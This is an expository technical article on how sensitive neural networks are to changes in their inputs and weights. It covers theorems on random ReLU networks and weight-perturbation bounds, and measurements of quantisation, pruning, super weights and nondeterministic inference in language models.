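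With enough layers, a network's output barely depends on its input. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if a network takes d input values and has at least d³ layers, all suitably wide, then with probability at least 0.9 its output is nearly the same for every input vector of Euclidean length 1. The output also has the same sign for all these vectors, so a classifier based on that sign has no adversarial examples among them, but it is useless because it puts them all in the same class. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, the required depth is about 29 billion layers, far more than any real network has.

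### Ordered and chaotic networks

Mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics, explains why sign units and ReLU units behave so differently. It treats each layer as infinitely wide, so that averages over its units become exact. Suppose that a layer has N inputs and weights of variance σ²/N, and write φ for the nonlinear function and h for the total entering a unit. When two inputs are almost the same, each layer multiplies the average squared difference between their hidden values by

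χ = σ² · (average of φ′(h)²),

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The factor σ² comes from the random weights, and the average comes from the nonlinearity, which multiplies each small change by its slope.

Small differences die out when χ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and grow until they are no longer small when χ is above 1 (the chaotic phase). At the critical point, χ = 1, their length stays roughly the same. After 100 layers, a typical small difference would be about 117 times its original length with χ = 1.1 and about 0.005 times its original length with χ = 0.9.

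A network's phase depends on its nonlinearity and the scale of its weights. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, a network without biases becomes chaotic when σ exceeds 1. As the weights become extremely large, tanh approaches the sign function, whose χ is infinite, so sign networks are as chaotic as possible. ReLU has slope 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so χ = σ²/2. He initialisation, a popular way to choose the starting weights, sets σ² = 2, which puts a ReLU network at the critical point.

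Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network without biases multiplies the hidden values and the differences between them by the same factor, so the angles between the hidden vectors for different inputs do not change. Larger weights therefore do not make such a network chaotic in any sense that affects its answers.

Critical initialisation thus shows that depth need not amplify small differences. But χ describes what happens to a typical difference, and an attacker can look for an unusual one that grows more.

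### Random ReLU networks are fragile anyway

Bartlett and colleagues prove that random ReLU networks of any fixed depth have adversarial examples. For a given input x with d values, there is very likely a change of length about ‖x‖/√d that reverses the sign of the output. This is about 1.8 per cent of the input's length for an image with 3,072 values, and about 0.26 per cent for one with 150,528.

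A linear function with random weights, w·x, is just as fragile. Only about 1/√d of the input's length lies along w, where d is the input dimension, so a small change to the input parallel to w is enough to flip the output's sign.

The proof shows that a random ReLU network behaves almost like a linear function near any given input. The network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Moving the input does switch some units, and Bartlett and colleagues write the resulting change in the gradient as a sum with one term for each layer. They bound each term using the narrowest layer before it. Later units receive information about the input only through that layer, which limits how many different ways they can respond. The total change in the gradient is small compared with the gradient itself, so following the gradient takes the input across the boundary, as it would for a linear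 function.

A single random linear layer already has this fragility, so depth does not cause it. The theorem gets weaker with depth, because the constant in front of ‖x‖/√d grows exponentially with the number of layers. Nobody knows how sensitivity changes between a fixed depth and the very large depths at which the output becomes constant.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound in the other direction for random networks as their hidden layers become infinitely wide. In that limit, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The nearest boundary is then very unlikely to be much closer than 1/√n times the size of the input, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of input values. This holds for any of the usual norms. The network may combine fully connected layers, convolutions,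 pooling and skip connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one.

They also prove that a direction chosen without looking at the network is much safer. In a fully connected network, moving an input by 3 per cent of its length in such a direction has at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching a boundary, however many input values there are. So the gap researchers see in trained classifiers between the effects of random and deliberately chosen changes already exists before training.

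The Lipschitz constants of these networks are consistent with this. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study ReLU networks with d inputs, L hidden layers and a variant of He initialisation. Without biases, the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean length is, up to a constant factor,

√(d · ln(eL)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. Going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies this expression by only about 2.4. The product of the layers' spectral norms is hopelessly pessimistic by comparison, because each square weight matrix can stretch some vector by a factor of about 2.8, and a hundred such factors multiply to about 10^45. The random matrices hardly ever stretch the same difference in turn.

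With this initialisation, the output for an input x is typically about as large as ‖x‖. Dividing it by the Lipschitz constant gives a certified distance of about ‖x‖/√(d · ln(eL)). Apart from constant factors and the slowly growing logarithm, this is the distance at which Bartlett and colleagues find adversarial examples, so a certificate based on the true Lipschitz constant is nearly as good as possible for these networks. The certified distance is small because the networks have many inputs rather than many layers.

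The formula has been proved only for extremely wide networks, whose width is at least of order d·L⁶·ln(eL). With ten hidden layers, that is more than a million times the number of inputs. For networks with biases, Dirksen and colleagues' best upper bound grows with the square root of the depth, while their lower bound still grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the depth.

### What survives training

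The noise sensitivity theorem cannot describe a typical trained image classifier. A noise sensitive network would give unrelated answers to an image and a slightly noisy copy, but trained classifiers usually handle mild noise well. If a network starts out noise sensitive, training must therefore remove that sensitivity. Jonasson and colleagues imagine training a deep random network on examples labelled by a noise stable one. The network begins noise sensitive and must be noise stable once it has learned the correct answer to every input. They do not know when the change would happen, or whether the network might switch back and forth before then.

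Araya and colleagues measured the effect of training on three-layer spiking networks. They randomly flipped between 1 and √n of the n inputs, or up to 28 pixels for a handwritten digit from MNIST. Training made the answers considerably less likely to change. It helped less on CIFAR-10, where the network also fitted its training images less accurately (84 per cent, compared with 98 per cent on MNIST).

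De Palma and colleagues studied changes chosen to alter a network's classification. They trained ReLU networks to separate odd digits from even ones, and to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. They then measured the distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example they could find, and compared it with the distance for random networks of the same design. Training made little difference to this distance on real MNIST images, but cut it to roughly a third on CIFAR-10.

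De Palma and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks may have relied on noise-like patterns in their training images, since their accuracy was 16.3 percentage points lower on new images. They also point out that no guarantee for random networks can hold for every trained one. If a network learns different labels for two nearly identical training images, a decision boundary has to pass between them.

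## In theory, how small a change to the weights can change the answer?

If a network's first layer is fully connected, changing that layer's weights can have the same effect on the later layers as any adversarial change to the input x. This is because the first layer uses x only through the product Wx, where W is its weight matrix.

### Turning an input change into a weight change

Suppose that adding r to x makes the network give a wrong answer. Leave x alone and add this matrix to W instead:

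ΔW = (Wr)xᵀ/‖x‖².

Here Wr is a column of numbers and xᵀ is the input written as a row, so their product is a table of the same shape as W. Since xᵀx = ‖x‖², multiplying ΔW by x gives Wr, and

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + Wr = W(x + r).

The later layers receive exactly what the adversarial example would have sent them, so the network makes the same mistake on the unaltered input.

The matrix ΔW has spectral norm ‖Wr‖/‖x‖, and ‖Wr‖ is at most ‖W‖·‖r‖. Therefore

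‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ ≤ ‖r‖/‖x‖.

If an input change of 2 per cent fools the network, a first-layer weight change of at most 2 per cent does too.

In the cat-and-dog network, lowering the first input from 3 to 2.4 changed the answer for (3, 1) from cat to dog. The formula keeps the input at (3, 1) and changes the rows of the first weight matrix from (1, −1) and (1, 1) to (0.82, −1.06) and (0.82, 0.94). The hidden values are then 1.4 and 3.4, the same as for the altered input, so the answer is again dog. Both changes have a relative size of 19 per cent.

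Bartlett and colleagues' result for random ReLU networks therefore also applies to changes in the weights. A relative change of about 1/√d in the first-layer weights, where d is the number of input values, is enough to reverse the sign of the output.

We can also convert a weight change U into an input change r if some r satisfies Wr = Ux. Lowering the cat-and-dog network's first weight from 1 to 0.6 has the same effect at (3, 1) as moving the input to (2.4, 1.6). But if the first layer has more units than inputs, some weight changes produce hidden values that no input could produce. Even when a matching r exists, it may be large.

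A similar relation holds for slopes. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that if a network's output responds weakly to changes in its first-layer weights, it also responds weakly to changes in its training inputs. The argument uses the product Wx of the first-layer weights W and the input x. For a single output, the slope with respect to x is at most ‖W‖/‖x‖ times the slope with respect to W. The paper also extends its bound to inputs near the training data.

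*On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) connects the slopes of the training loss with respect to the inputs with its average curvature with respect to the weights. In its experiments, the two quantities rose together as networks became wider, peaked near the width at which a network could just fit its training data, and then fell together.

### One input at a time

The weight change ΔW is designed for a single input, but it affects others too. The altered network treats another input x′ as though someone had added

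r · (xᵀx′)/‖x‖²

to it. If x′ is as long as x and the angle between them is 60 degrees, it receives half of r. If they are at right angles, it receives nothing. The argument does not tell us whether the network's answer on x′ will change, and it does not provide one small weight change that spoils every answer.

Different inputs may also need incompatible changes. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) considers a matrix A that moves each input x by Ax, which corresponds to the weight change ΔW = WA. For a single input, some A produces any given move, and moving an image of length 10 by 0.5 takes a spectral norm of only 0.05. But suppose we want to move two such images, which are only 1 apart, by 0.5 each in directions at right angles to each other. Then A must map their difference, which has length 1, to a vector of length about 0.71, so its spectral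 norm must be at least 0.71.

Convolutional layers need a separate argument because they use the same weights at every position. A 3 by 3 filter for colour images has 27 weights. If it produces 1,024 outputs from a 32 by 32 pixel image, a change to the filter would have to satisfy 1,024 equations with 27 unknowns to have exactly the same effect as r, which is usually impossible. Some other small change to the filter may still cause a mistake, but the formula does not give it.

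### Changes in every layer

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, bound the effect of changing all the layers at once. Their result covers ReLU networks with d layers and no offsets. Let W_i be the weights of layer i, U_i the change to them, and B the greatest length an input can have. If ‖U_i‖ is at most ‖W_i‖/d in every layer, the list of scores moves by at most

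e · B · (‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_d‖) · (‖U_1‖/‖W_1‖ + … + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖),

where e is about 2.718 and the norms of the matrices are spectral norms.

Consider three layers of spectral norm 2, inputs of length up to 10, and a change of 1 per cent in each layer. The factors are:

- B = 10. Weights multiply the numbers that reach them, so the same weight change has twice the effect on an input twice as long.
- The product of the norms is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. This is the product bound on how much the network can stretch its input.
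- The sum of the relative changes is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03.
- The factor e allows for the altered layers stretching more than the original ones.

Multiplying these gives 6.5. For comparison, suppose every layer doubles its input and the altered layers multiply it by 2.02. A positive input of length 10 then produces an output of length 82.4 instead of 80, a change of only 2.4.

Most of this gap comes from the factor e, which we can trace through the proof. If Δ_i is the distance between the original and altered outputs of layer i, then

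Δ_{i+1} ≤ (‖W_{i+1}‖ + ‖U_{i+1}‖) · Δ_i + ‖U_{i+1}‖ · (length of the original output of layer i).

The first term is the inherited error, magnified by the altered layer. The second is new error from the change in this layer's weights. Mhaskar and Poggio's theorem on the propagation of errors has the same two parts. Since each layer's norm can grow by a factor of at most 1 + 1/d, all d layers contribute a factor of at most (1 + 1/d)^d, which is less than e. If the weights change by 1 per cent, the same proof gives a factor of 1.01³, or about 1.03, and the bound falls to 2.5.

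The product of norms can make the bound much larger in deep networks. With the same inputs and relative changes, the bound for ten layers of spectral norm 1 is 2.7, but it rises to about 2,800 if each norm is 2.

Szegedy and colleagues' layer bounds for AlexNet multiply to about 790,000. AlexNet has offsets and other features that the theorem excludes, but as an illustration, we can put this product into the formula. Suppose an image has length 190 and its margin is 10. The formula then guarantees that the answer stays the same only if the relative change in each of the eight layers is below about two parts in a billion. Storing a weight as an ordinary 32-bit number can change it by up to 60 parts in a billion.

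### Random and chosen weight changes

Neyshabur and colleagues wanted to explain why networks perform well on new data, not to protect them against faults. They used a PAC-Bayesian theorem, which relates performance on new data to how well a network tolerates random noise in its weights. The more noise the weights can take before the outputs change by more than the margins allow, the better the guarantee on new data.

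Random noise is usually much less harmful than a chosen change of the same length. Take a network of ten layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and add independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. By the inequality that Neyshabur and colleagues use, there is at least an even chance that the noise has spectral norm below about 146σ in every layer. The noise in each layer, treated as a list of a million numbers, has a Euclidean length of about 1,000σ. A chosen change of that length can be concentrated in a single direction, which gives it a spectral norm of 1,000σ.

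The difference is even larger than in this comparison. For small changes, one class's lead over another is nearly a linear function of the weights, so the square-root rule for pixels applies here too. With the million weights in one of these layers, the most effective change moves the lead about 1,000 times as far as a typical random change of the same length.

Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, criticise the earlier analysis for relying on spectral norms and for adding equally strong noise to every weight, even though trained networks are much more sensitive to changes in some weights than in others. They instead use a matrix that records these differences and allow more noise where it does less harm. Their bounds on performance are comparable to or tighter than earlier ones.

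### The same function with different weights

The absolute size of a weight change can be misleading, because many sets of weights compute the same function. In a ReLU network without offsets, we can double all the weights in one layer and halve those in the next without changing any output. A change of 0.1 is then relatively smaller in the first layer and larger in the second than before. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) avoids this problem by limiting each layer's change to a fixed fraction of the size of its weights. Neyshabur and colleagues' bound also avoids it by using relative changes.

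We can also rescale a single unit, which neither method accounts for. If we multiply the weights entering the first hidden unit of the cat-and-dog network by 10 and divide those leaving it by 10, the network computes exactly the same scores, but the product of its spectral norms rises from 2.83 to 20.1.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, prove a bound that does not change under this rescaling. The bound compares products of weights along paths from inputs to outputs. In the example, the factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel along every path through the rescaled unit. Gonon and colleagues show that their bound is sharper than earlier ones and covers many modern designs, including networks with skip connections.

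### Moving every weight a little

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, limit how much each weight can change, rather than the overall size of the change to the weight matrix. If every weight in one layer can change by up to ε, each unit's total input can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs. The pixel values of a typical MNIST digit add up to about 100, so changing every first-layer weight by 0.01 can change each unit's total input by about 1.

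Each later hidden layer can multiply this error by at most its largest row sum, which is the largest total of the magnitudes of the weights entering any one unit. At the output, the lead of class i over class j depends on the difference between the two classes' rows of weights. For a change in any layer before the last, Tsai and colleagues' bound on the loss of lead is therefore

ε · (sum of incoming magnitudes) · (product of later row sums) · (sum of magnitudes of row i − row j).

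In the cat-and-dog network, the magnitudes of the input (3, 1) add up to 4. The rows for cat and dog are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their difference is (2, 2), whose magnitudes also add up to 4. There are no hidden layers in between, so the bound is 4 × 4 × ε = 16ε. Since the margin is 2, the answer cannot change as long as ε is below 0.125. This threshold is exact, because lowering all four first-layer weights by 0.125 produces a tie.

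When all layers change, Tsai and colleagues add up the errors that start in each layer, using enlarged hidden values to allow for changes in earlier layers. The resulting bound guarantees that the cat-and-dog network's answer stays the same for ε up to about 0.069, while the smallest ε that produces a tie is about 0.075. The bound can be much looser in a deep network because it multiplies many worst-case row sums.

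They also tested four-layer networks on MNIST with a version of projected gradient descent that changes the weights instead of the pixels. A network trained in the usual way was fragile. They added two penalties during training, one for the error that their theorem predicts and one for large row and column sums. With the best settings, this about doubled the area under the curve of accuracy against attack size. Training the network against the weight attack did not work well.

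### Adversarial training does not protect the weights

Training a network to resist input changes does not necessarily protect it against weight changes. In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), the same four researchers attacked small MNIST networks by changing the input pixels and the weights at the same time, with a separate limit on the size of each change. A network adversarially trained against pixel changes withstood them but was less robust to weight changes than an ordinary network. A network trained to resist weight changes was only slightly more robust to pixel changes than the ordinary one.

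This is consistent with the formula for ΔW, which turns a small harmful input change into a small harmful weight change. Removing those input changes therefore removes one source of small harmful weight changes. But an attacker can still change later layers, or change the first layer in a way that would correspond to a large input change. Adversarial training does not test the network against either kind of change.

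Adding a penalty for sensitivity to weights improved the adversarially trained network's overall score by about 24 per cent, averaged over a range of pixel and weight changes. These experiments used one small network design and one easy set of images. They show that adversarial training can make a network more vulnerable to changes in its weights, but not how often this happens in large networks.

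### The smallest change to one layer

The bounds so far limit how much harm a weight change can do. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, instead calculate the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen set of scores. For a single input, let h be the list of numbers entering the layer and z = Wh the list it produces before its nonlinearity. Let z̃ be a list that would make the later layers give the chosen scores. The smallest change is

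ΔW* = (z̃ − z)hᵀ/‖h‖²,

and its length is ‖z̃ − z‖/‖h‖. In the first layer, h is the input x. If the chosen scores are those of an adversarial example x + r, then z̃ − z can be Wr, and this is the formula at the start of this section.

No smaller change reaches z̃. Any other change that reaches it differs from ΔW* by a matrix Q with Qh = 0, because both changes have the same effect on h. Each row of Q is then at right angles to h, while each row of ΔW* is a multiple of h, so adding Q can only make the change larger.

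The distance ‖z̃ − z‖ is this layer's equivalent of the margin at the output. If the later layers strongly magnify differences, a small change here is enough to close a large gap at the output. A layer is most sensitive to changes in its weights when this distance is short and its input has a large norm.

At the input (3, 1), the first layer of the cat-and-dog network is more sensitive to weight changes than the last. If we change only the first layer, a tie requires the sum of the hidden values to fall from 6 to 5. The shortest way is to lower each by 0.5, a move of length 0.71. We divide this by the input's length, 3.16, to get a weight change of 0.22. If we change only the last layer, a tie requires cat's score to fall by 1 and dog's to rise by 1, a move of length 1.41. We divide this by the length of the hidden values, 4.47, to get a weight change of 0.32.

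These lengths still depend on which weights we use to represent the function. Multiplying the weights into the first hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the first layer's figure from 0.22 to 0.31.

The formula also requires the later layers to be locally invertible, meaning we can work backwards from the new scores to a nearby z̃. ReLU and pooling often prevent this. Evans and Tanner can sometimes choose a suitable z̃ anyway, but the result is then only an upper limit on the smallest change. The formula takes the new scores as given, so a different set of wrong scores might need a smaller change.

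For several inputs, we replace hᵀ/‖h‖² in the formula with a pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest exact solution if one exists and the closest fit otherwise. If we want to change the scores for three inputs and keep them the same for all the others, the smallest exact solution has rank at most three. But it may be large if the layer receives similar signals for inputs that we want to treat differently, like the two images that were only 1 apart.

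### A bound for any set of layers

Evans and Tanner also prove a bound that does not require invertibility. Write θ for the list of all the weights and Δθ for the change to them. If L_θ is a Lipschitz constant for the scores as a function of the weights, with the input fixed, a change can alter the answer only if

margin ≤ √2 · L_θ · ‖Δθ‖.

Any harmful change must therefore have length at least margin/(√2·L_θ). The certificate for inputs has the same form. In the cat-and-dog network, L_θ is 6.32 for the first layer and 4.47 for the last. The bound gives 0.22 and 0.32, which are exactly the lengths of the smallest harmful changes.

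When several layers change at once, however, no single finite constant bounds the slope for all possible weights. In the network w₂·w₁·x, for example, the slope with respect to w₁ is w₂·x, which can be arbitrarily large. For large networks, Evans and Tanner estimate the slope at the current weights, so their figures are reliable only for small changes. Neyshabur and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the relative change in each layer.

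To test the exact formula, Evans and Tanner trained a five-layer network to sort points in a plane into four classes. It used LeakyReLU, a version of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, which makes it invertible. They retrained one layer at a time to change the answer at one point, with three different penalties on the length of the change.

| Layer | Smallest change by the formula | Shortest retrained change that succeeded | Longest retrained change that failed |
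|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.091 |

No change shorter than the formula's value succeeded. In the last two layers, retraining found successful changes within 7 per cent of that value. The larger gaps in the first three layers are less informative, because only the weakest penalty allowed a change large enough to succeed in those layers.

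A second test used a ten-layer network without nonlinearities. Evans and Tanner gave one training point a new label and retrained the network while penalising changes to its weights. When they retrained a single layer, the first layer needed the largest change. The second needed much less, and the amount then rose gradually with depth before falling at the last layer. Retraining more layers together reduced the total change. The smallest possible change can't increase when more layers are retrained, because the extra layers can be left unchanged.

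The general bound stayed below the changes that retraining found and varied across layers in a similar way. Such a bound can weaken exponentially with depth in the worst case, but here it was of the same order of magnitude as the actual changes. One reason is that it used the norm of the later layers' combined matrix, not the product of their separate norms, so stretching in one layer could cancel shrinking in another. Evans and Tanner repeated the experiment with ReLU and tanh networks and report similar plots.

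### What compression removes

Low-rank compression is a weight change that nobody chooses in order to cause mistakes. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one input direction and pushes the output in another, and then drops the weakest pieces. For the last layer, Evans and Tanner show that each dropped piece changes the lead of one class over another by the product of three numbers:

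A piece's effect on the choice between two classes is its strength, multiplied by how far the signal points in its input direction, multiplied by how far its output direction favours one class over the other.

If either of the last two is zero, dropping the piece does not affect the lead, however strong the piece is. The answer changes only if the total loss exceeds the margin. They checked this on a ResNet18, an image classifier they trained for a separate security experiment. For one ordinary image, the margin was 19.24. Reducing the last layer's rank from 10 to 9, 8 or 7 lowered the margin by about 4.3, and reducing it to 6 lowered the margin by 6.0. Neither loss exceeded the original margin, so the answer stayed the same.

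Evans and Tanner also applied both methods to Phi-2, a language model whose compressed matrices have a full rank of 2,560. Since the exact formula does not strictly apply, they replaced the later layers with a linear approximation at the current weights. This suggested that compression to a rank of about 1,900 would leave the outputs unchanged on the validation examples they considered. The general bound allowed less compression, to a rank of about 2,100. Later layers were more sensitive than earlier ones, both in the linear approximation and when they compressed the model.

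## What happens when the weights of working networks are disturbed?

Neyshabur and colleagues' bound guarantees an unchanged answer from AlexNet only if each layer's weights change by less than about two parts in a billion. Engineers routinely change the weights of large language models by tens of millions of times that amount, and the models usually keep working. But in some models, removing a single well-chosen weight turns the output into gibberish.

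### Rounding every weight

A large language model normally stores each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, and a 2-bit weight only four. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces the allowed values evenly between the smallest and largest weights in a group and moves each weight to the closest allowed value.

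Storing weights in only a few bits changes them substantially. If the weights follow a bell curve, storing them in R bits each changes the weight vector by at least about 2^−R of its Euclidean length, which is 6 per cent for 4 bits, 12.5 per cent for 3 bits and 25 per cent for 2 bits. In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) measured the error of ordinary 2-bit rounding on three language models, and it corresponds to a change of just over 50 per cent.

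*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six tests of mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. The two models have about 4 billion and 30 billion weights.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | Qwen3-4B, 3 bits | Qwen3-30B, 4 bits | Qwen3-30B, 3 bits |
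|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding (16 bits) | 72.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Round-to-nearest | 61.2 | not reported | 75.6 | not reported |
| GPTQ | 71.6 | 67.1 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| AWQ | 73.2 | 45.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| HQQ | 70.7 | 55.4 | 77.3 | 64.4 |

Each test had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. At 4 bits, the larger model had no measurable loss, and the smaller one had a large loss only with round-to-nearest. At 3 bits, the result depended heavily on the quantization method. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) similarly found that 4-bit weights were nearly lossless for earlier reasoning models and that 3-bit weights were risky.

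GPTQ does better than round-to-nearest on the smaller model because it takes the layer's inputs into account. If W is a layer's weight matrix and Ŵ its rounded version, GPTQ looks for a Ŵ that keeps ‖(W − Ŵ)x‖² small on average over inputs x from a sample of text. It rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. The weights still change a lot, but mostly in directions where typical inputs have small components.

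Rounding can damage a model in ways that accuracy does not measure. Lian and colleagues also counted tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. At 3 bits, Qwen3-4B's reasoning became 49 per cent longer with GPTQ and nearly four times as long with HQQ. Even at 4 bits, the rounded model took 292 seconds to answer one set of questions, compared with 285 for the unrounded model, although it produced each token faster.

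The usual methods round each weight separately, and at 2 bits they fail completely. Sukthanker and colleagues found that the score of Phi-4-mini, a small language model, fell from 71.0 per cent on seven question-answering tests to about 29 per cent, which is the level of guessing. When the researchers rounded several weights together, choosing from a list of allowed combinations, the 2-bit model scored 61.8 per cent. Briefly training only the entries in the list raised this to 63.8 per cent.

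The rounding method therefore caused the collapse, and a model can remain usable with its weights rounded to 2 bits. With the better method, Phi-4-mini still kept only 51 per cent of its original score on tasks that require longer written answers, such as mathematics and programming. Llama-3.1-8B kept 62 per cent, and Qwen3-30B kept all of its score.

Stored facts may be more fragile than general ability. *Linger and Lose* (2026) measured how much factual knowledge small networks with 25 million weights held. When the weights were rounded after training, the score was about 1.7 at 8 bits, between 0.12 and 0.17 at 4 bits, and zero at 3 bits. A network trained with 4-bit weights from the start scored 1.0, so 4-bit weights can hold many more facts than remain after rounding to 4 bits. The study did not test methods that round several weights together.

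### Removing weights

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The model had been changed for a security experiment, so the figures for the original may differ somewhat.

The network's average accuracy was 71.9 per cent before pruning and 66.0 per cent after the smallest 20 per cent of its weights were removed. Wanda and SparseGPT, two methods that also use the inputs each weight receives to choose which weights to remove, cut the same share and left accuracy at 72.0 and 71.7 per cent. When half the weights were removed, accuracy fell to 55.2 per cent with Wanda and 58.0 per cent with SparseGPT. The loss varied by task: with SparseGPT, accuracy fell from 71.1 to 65.2 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, but from 70.1 to 35.4 per cent on a programming test.

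Some chips run faster if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This pattern also removes half the weights, but average accuracy fell to 33.3 per cent with Wanda and 38.9 per cent with SparseGPT. It often forces a method to delete a useful weight and keep a less useful one nearby, so the number of deleted weights is a poor guide to the damage.

Retraining can make up for heavier pruning. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed layers from language models and then trained them to turn text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Performance fell only a little when 30 to 50 per cent was pruned, but fell sharply as the models shrank towards a billion weights.

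### A few very large activations

The numbers that pass between layers are called activations, and some systems round these too. In language models, a few activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, which makes simple rounding inaccurate. If a group of activations lies between −1 and 1, sixteen evenly spaced levels are about 0.13 apart. If one activation in the group is 100, the levels must cover −1 to 100 and are 6.7 apart, so all the other activations round to the same value.

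Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that storing the largest activations separately at full precision makes round-to-nearest quantization competitive with more elaborate methods. They also traced these activations to individual weights.

### One critical weight

Yu and colleagues call these weights super weights. Most of the models they examined have no more than three, and the most they found in any model was six. Llama-7B, with about 7 billion weights, has one. Setting it to zero cut the model's average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, not far above guessing. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. (A model that always chose evenly among k possible next tokens would have a perplexity of k.)

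As a control, removing the 7,000 largest other weights while keeping the super weight lowered accuracy only to 69.2 per cent and raised perplexity only to 6.08. Some of those weights were larger than the super weight, so this nearly harmless change was bigger in Euclidean length than removing the super weight alone.

The super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an already unusually large input to produce an enormous activation. Skip connections carry this activation through the rest of the network at the same size and position, whatever the prompt. Removing the weight shrinks the activation by 75 per cent. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, accuracy recovered to 50.1 per cent, so the activation accounts for a little under half of the damage.

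Without its super weight, the model tends to predict common words that carry little meaning. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. After the weight was removed, the most probable word was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five broke down. Removing two weights raised OLMo-1B's perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose about as much, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, so a model can lose the ability to write and still rank four given answers fairly well.

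They also removed the two largest weights from each of five other models, which had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. This experiment is weak evidence for that, because Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for large activations and had already shown that removing other large weights does little.

Super weights may be rarer in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In *Language models are getting harder to kill* (2025), Wesel tested four such models and found that only Qwen3 had weights whose removal stopped it from writing coherent text. These weights were in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified. It had found that removing those three, of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B, makes the model's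 output repetitive and uninformative. Wesel suggests that Qwen3's training lets its experts specialise more, but did not test this.

Similarly, a handful of chosen bit errors in a computer's memory can destroy a network's accuracy, while a far larger number of random errors usually has little effect.

### Rounding during the calculation

A model's output can also change even when its stored weights stay the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Software for graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, picks an order that is fast for the chip and for the number of requests the chip is handling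 together (the batch size).

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and under greedy decoding it always picks the one with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

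The differences came from changes in batch size, which depends on how busy a server is. When the researchers kept the order of the additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such differences affect test results. They ran four models on 12 set-ups that combined two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's results across the set-ups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult mathematics problems, when the models ran in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The first two models write long chains of reasoning.

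| Model | Accuracy (percentage points) | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 119 |

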